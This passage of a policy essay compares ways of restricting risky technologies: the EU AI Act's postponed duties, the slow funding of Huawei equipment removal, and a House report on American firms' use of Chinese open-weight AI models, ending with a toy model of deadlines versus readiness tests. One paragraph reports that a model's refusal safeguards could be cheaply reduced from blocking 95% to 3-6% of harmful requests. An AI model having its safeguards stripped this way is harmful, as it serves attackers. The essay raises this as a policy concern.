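| AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Watermarking by generative systems already on the market by August 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
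| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council say that late standards and national frameworks made compliance more burdensome than expected. Fixed dates give companies more certainty than the Commission's test would have, and companies that help write the standards gain less by working slowly. But White & Case note that many of the standards and guidelines are still unfinished. If they are late again, legislators will have to either enforce duties that companies don't fully understand or move the dates a second time. Companies may also be harder to convince that the new dates are final, because legislators have already moved them once.

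Postponement also affects which systems the duties will ever cover. The Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarifies who benefits. In general, those systems are exempt unless their developers significantly change the design. A hiring system launched in mid-2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable but can now fall within the grace period, so a delay of 16 months may exempt some systems for much longer than that.

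The new ban on intimate images, by contrast, covers systems intended to make such images, and also general systems whose users can predictably and repeatedly make them if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market if its provider adds adequate safeguards. This ties the restriction to the readiness of safeguards, but a provider gains nothing by delaying them, because its product is unlawful until they are in place.

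### The order to remove Huawei equipment came before the money

In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. In March 2020, Congress passed a law that led regulators to require carriers receiving federal subsidies to remove the equipment. Congress also promised to reimburse the smaller carriers.

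Ericsson, Nokia and others already sold replacements, so the main problem was money. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020. By July 2022, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which ran the programme, had approved claims of about $4.98 billion and could pay less than 40 percent of each carrier's approved costs. Carriers had a year from their first payment to finish, but many asked for extensions because they could not afford the rest of the work. Some warned they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four years after the order.

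During those years, the equipment that Congress considered dangerous stayed in many of the networks. The FCC could hardly enforce its deadline, because rural customers might have lost service, including emergency calls. Congress could have avoided most of this by estimating the cost first and approving the money along with the order. It could also have acted soon after the 2012 warning, when carriers had less equipment to replace.

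### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) think the United States is repeating this mistake with AI. They published a joint report on November 20, after a seven-month investigation of how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen argue that officials warned about Huawei early but acted far too late.

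American companies use these models a lot, though nobody knows exactly how much. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) reports that in August, 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Neither figure measures use across the economy, because people can download a model without ever running it, and OpenRouter's data leaves out companies that run models on their own machines.

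The committees examined three companies in more detail:

- Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.
- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to significant use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.

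DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. This is much less alarming than the comparison with Huawei. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash's estimate doesn't support that warning for a company with skilled engineers. However, the committees' case studies were all technology companies, which are probably among the quickest to switch. Replacement could be much slower in a hospital or water company that bought software without knowing which model it contained, and tracing modified copies is difficult.

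Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, also develops the Grok models, so Cursor has an in-house alternative that most businesses lack.

The main obstacle for other companies is the lack of an equally good American model. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. American models accessed through a provider's servers can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. A company could switch to a closed American model, but it would often pay more and lose the freedom to modify the model and run it on its own machines.

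### Restrict some uses and fund an alternative

The committees propose to restrict some uses of Chinese AI models and fund an alternative. They would bar the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and, subject to a narrow waiver process, from federal systems and contract work. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that federal cybersecurity grants could not pay for the models. Other private companies could keep using them. A national initiative would give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training, and federal agencies would buy the results.

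Limiting the ban to some uses reduces the harm of imposing it before the alternative is ready, and guaranteed federal purchases give developers a reason to build that alternative. But if Congress passed the ban quickly and funded the initiative years later, contractors would be in the same position as the rural carriers. A waiver that expires when a comparable American model becomes available would prevent some of that damage, as long as someone other than the contractor judged whether the model was comparable.

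Some objections predate the report and addressed broader bans. Writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, JP Schnapper-Casteras argued in July that a general ban would hurt American startups while their foreign rivals kept the models. He cited a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. He also asked how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved. He preferred prosecuting fraud and theft, but accepted that the government may choose not to buy Chinese models. He is also a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so he may have an interest in the outcome.

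The same month, more than 200 organisations, including DoorDash, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They acknowledged that a developer loses control of open weights after release but opposed prohibiting them, partly because defenders need capable models too. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after its break-in. The signatories asked the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for shared training data and tests. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) likewise calls on the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority.

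Uren finds the committees' evidence of security risks "a bit handwavy" because any AI system may have flaws that ordinary tests miss, but he strongly supports the American initiative. The two sides therefore mostly agree on building a replacement but disagree on how much to restrict before it exists.

The committees also worry about attackers, but their proposed ban would do little to stop them. Criminals can download the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, regardless of what American contractors are allowed to use. The committees report that the model's safeguards originally blocked about 95 percent of harmful requests. For an estimated $4,400, someone could reduce that to between 3 and 6 percent. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

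An American open-weight model of the same ability could be just as easy to misuse, and publishing one would add to the supply of such models. If a rule is based only on a model's origin, replacing Chinese models with American ones could therefore be like replacing BPA with BPS. An American model might well reduce the risks of dependence on China and of hidden Chinese influence. To show that it is safer in other ways, testers would have to compare it with the model it replaces, checking for insecure code, hidden behaviour and easily removable safeguards.

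### Combining a readiness test with a deadline

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the risks of each design. Suppose that each month of using the risky option causes 1 unit more harm than the replacement would, and each month with neither option causes 4 units of harm, counting lost benefits and harm from fallbacks. The replacement will be ready within 48 months, with every date equally likely.

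Moving a fixed deadline back by a month adds 1 unit of harm, but saves 4 units if the replacement still isn't ready. If *h* is the monthly harm from waiting and *g* is the monthly cost of having neither option, the best deadline is the date at which

probability that the replacement is not ready = *h* / *g*.

Here that probability is one quarter, which puts the deadline at month 36. The expected loss is 42 units, with 36 from harm before the deadline and an average of 6 from a possible gap after it. If *h* is at least as large as *g*, the government should restrict immediately.

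| Rule | Expected loss if companies report readiness honestly | Expected loss if they stall as long as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline at month 36 | 42 | 42 |
| Readiness test with no deadline | 24 | No limit |
| Readiness test, with month 36 as the latest date | 28.5 | 42 |

If companies are honest, a readiness test does best because the restriction starts exactly when the replacement is ready. Without a final date, however, it does worse than the fixed deadline once companies delay the restriction by more than 18 months on average. Users of chromium trioxide gained more than twice that much time from a slow decision alone. Adding a final date makes the outcome slightly worse if everyone is honest, but limits the loss if they aren't.

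The model assumes that the rule doesn't affect when the replacement arrives, which is too simple. A firm deadline pushed companies to develop CFC replacements sooner, whereas a readiness test gives the makers of the risky option a reason to delay the replacement. Both effects favour having a final date. But a final date is useful only if companies expect the government to keep it, and they have less reason to expect that if the government hasn't funded the replacement or has already moved the date.

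A developer that sells the risky model should not run the test that decides whether a rival's replacement is good enough. A public body such as AISI could compare the two on tasks that users need, check the replacement for the dangers that led to the restriction, and publish the result. For an unreleased model, officials can put the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU did for image generators, and keep the restriction in place until the developer passes.
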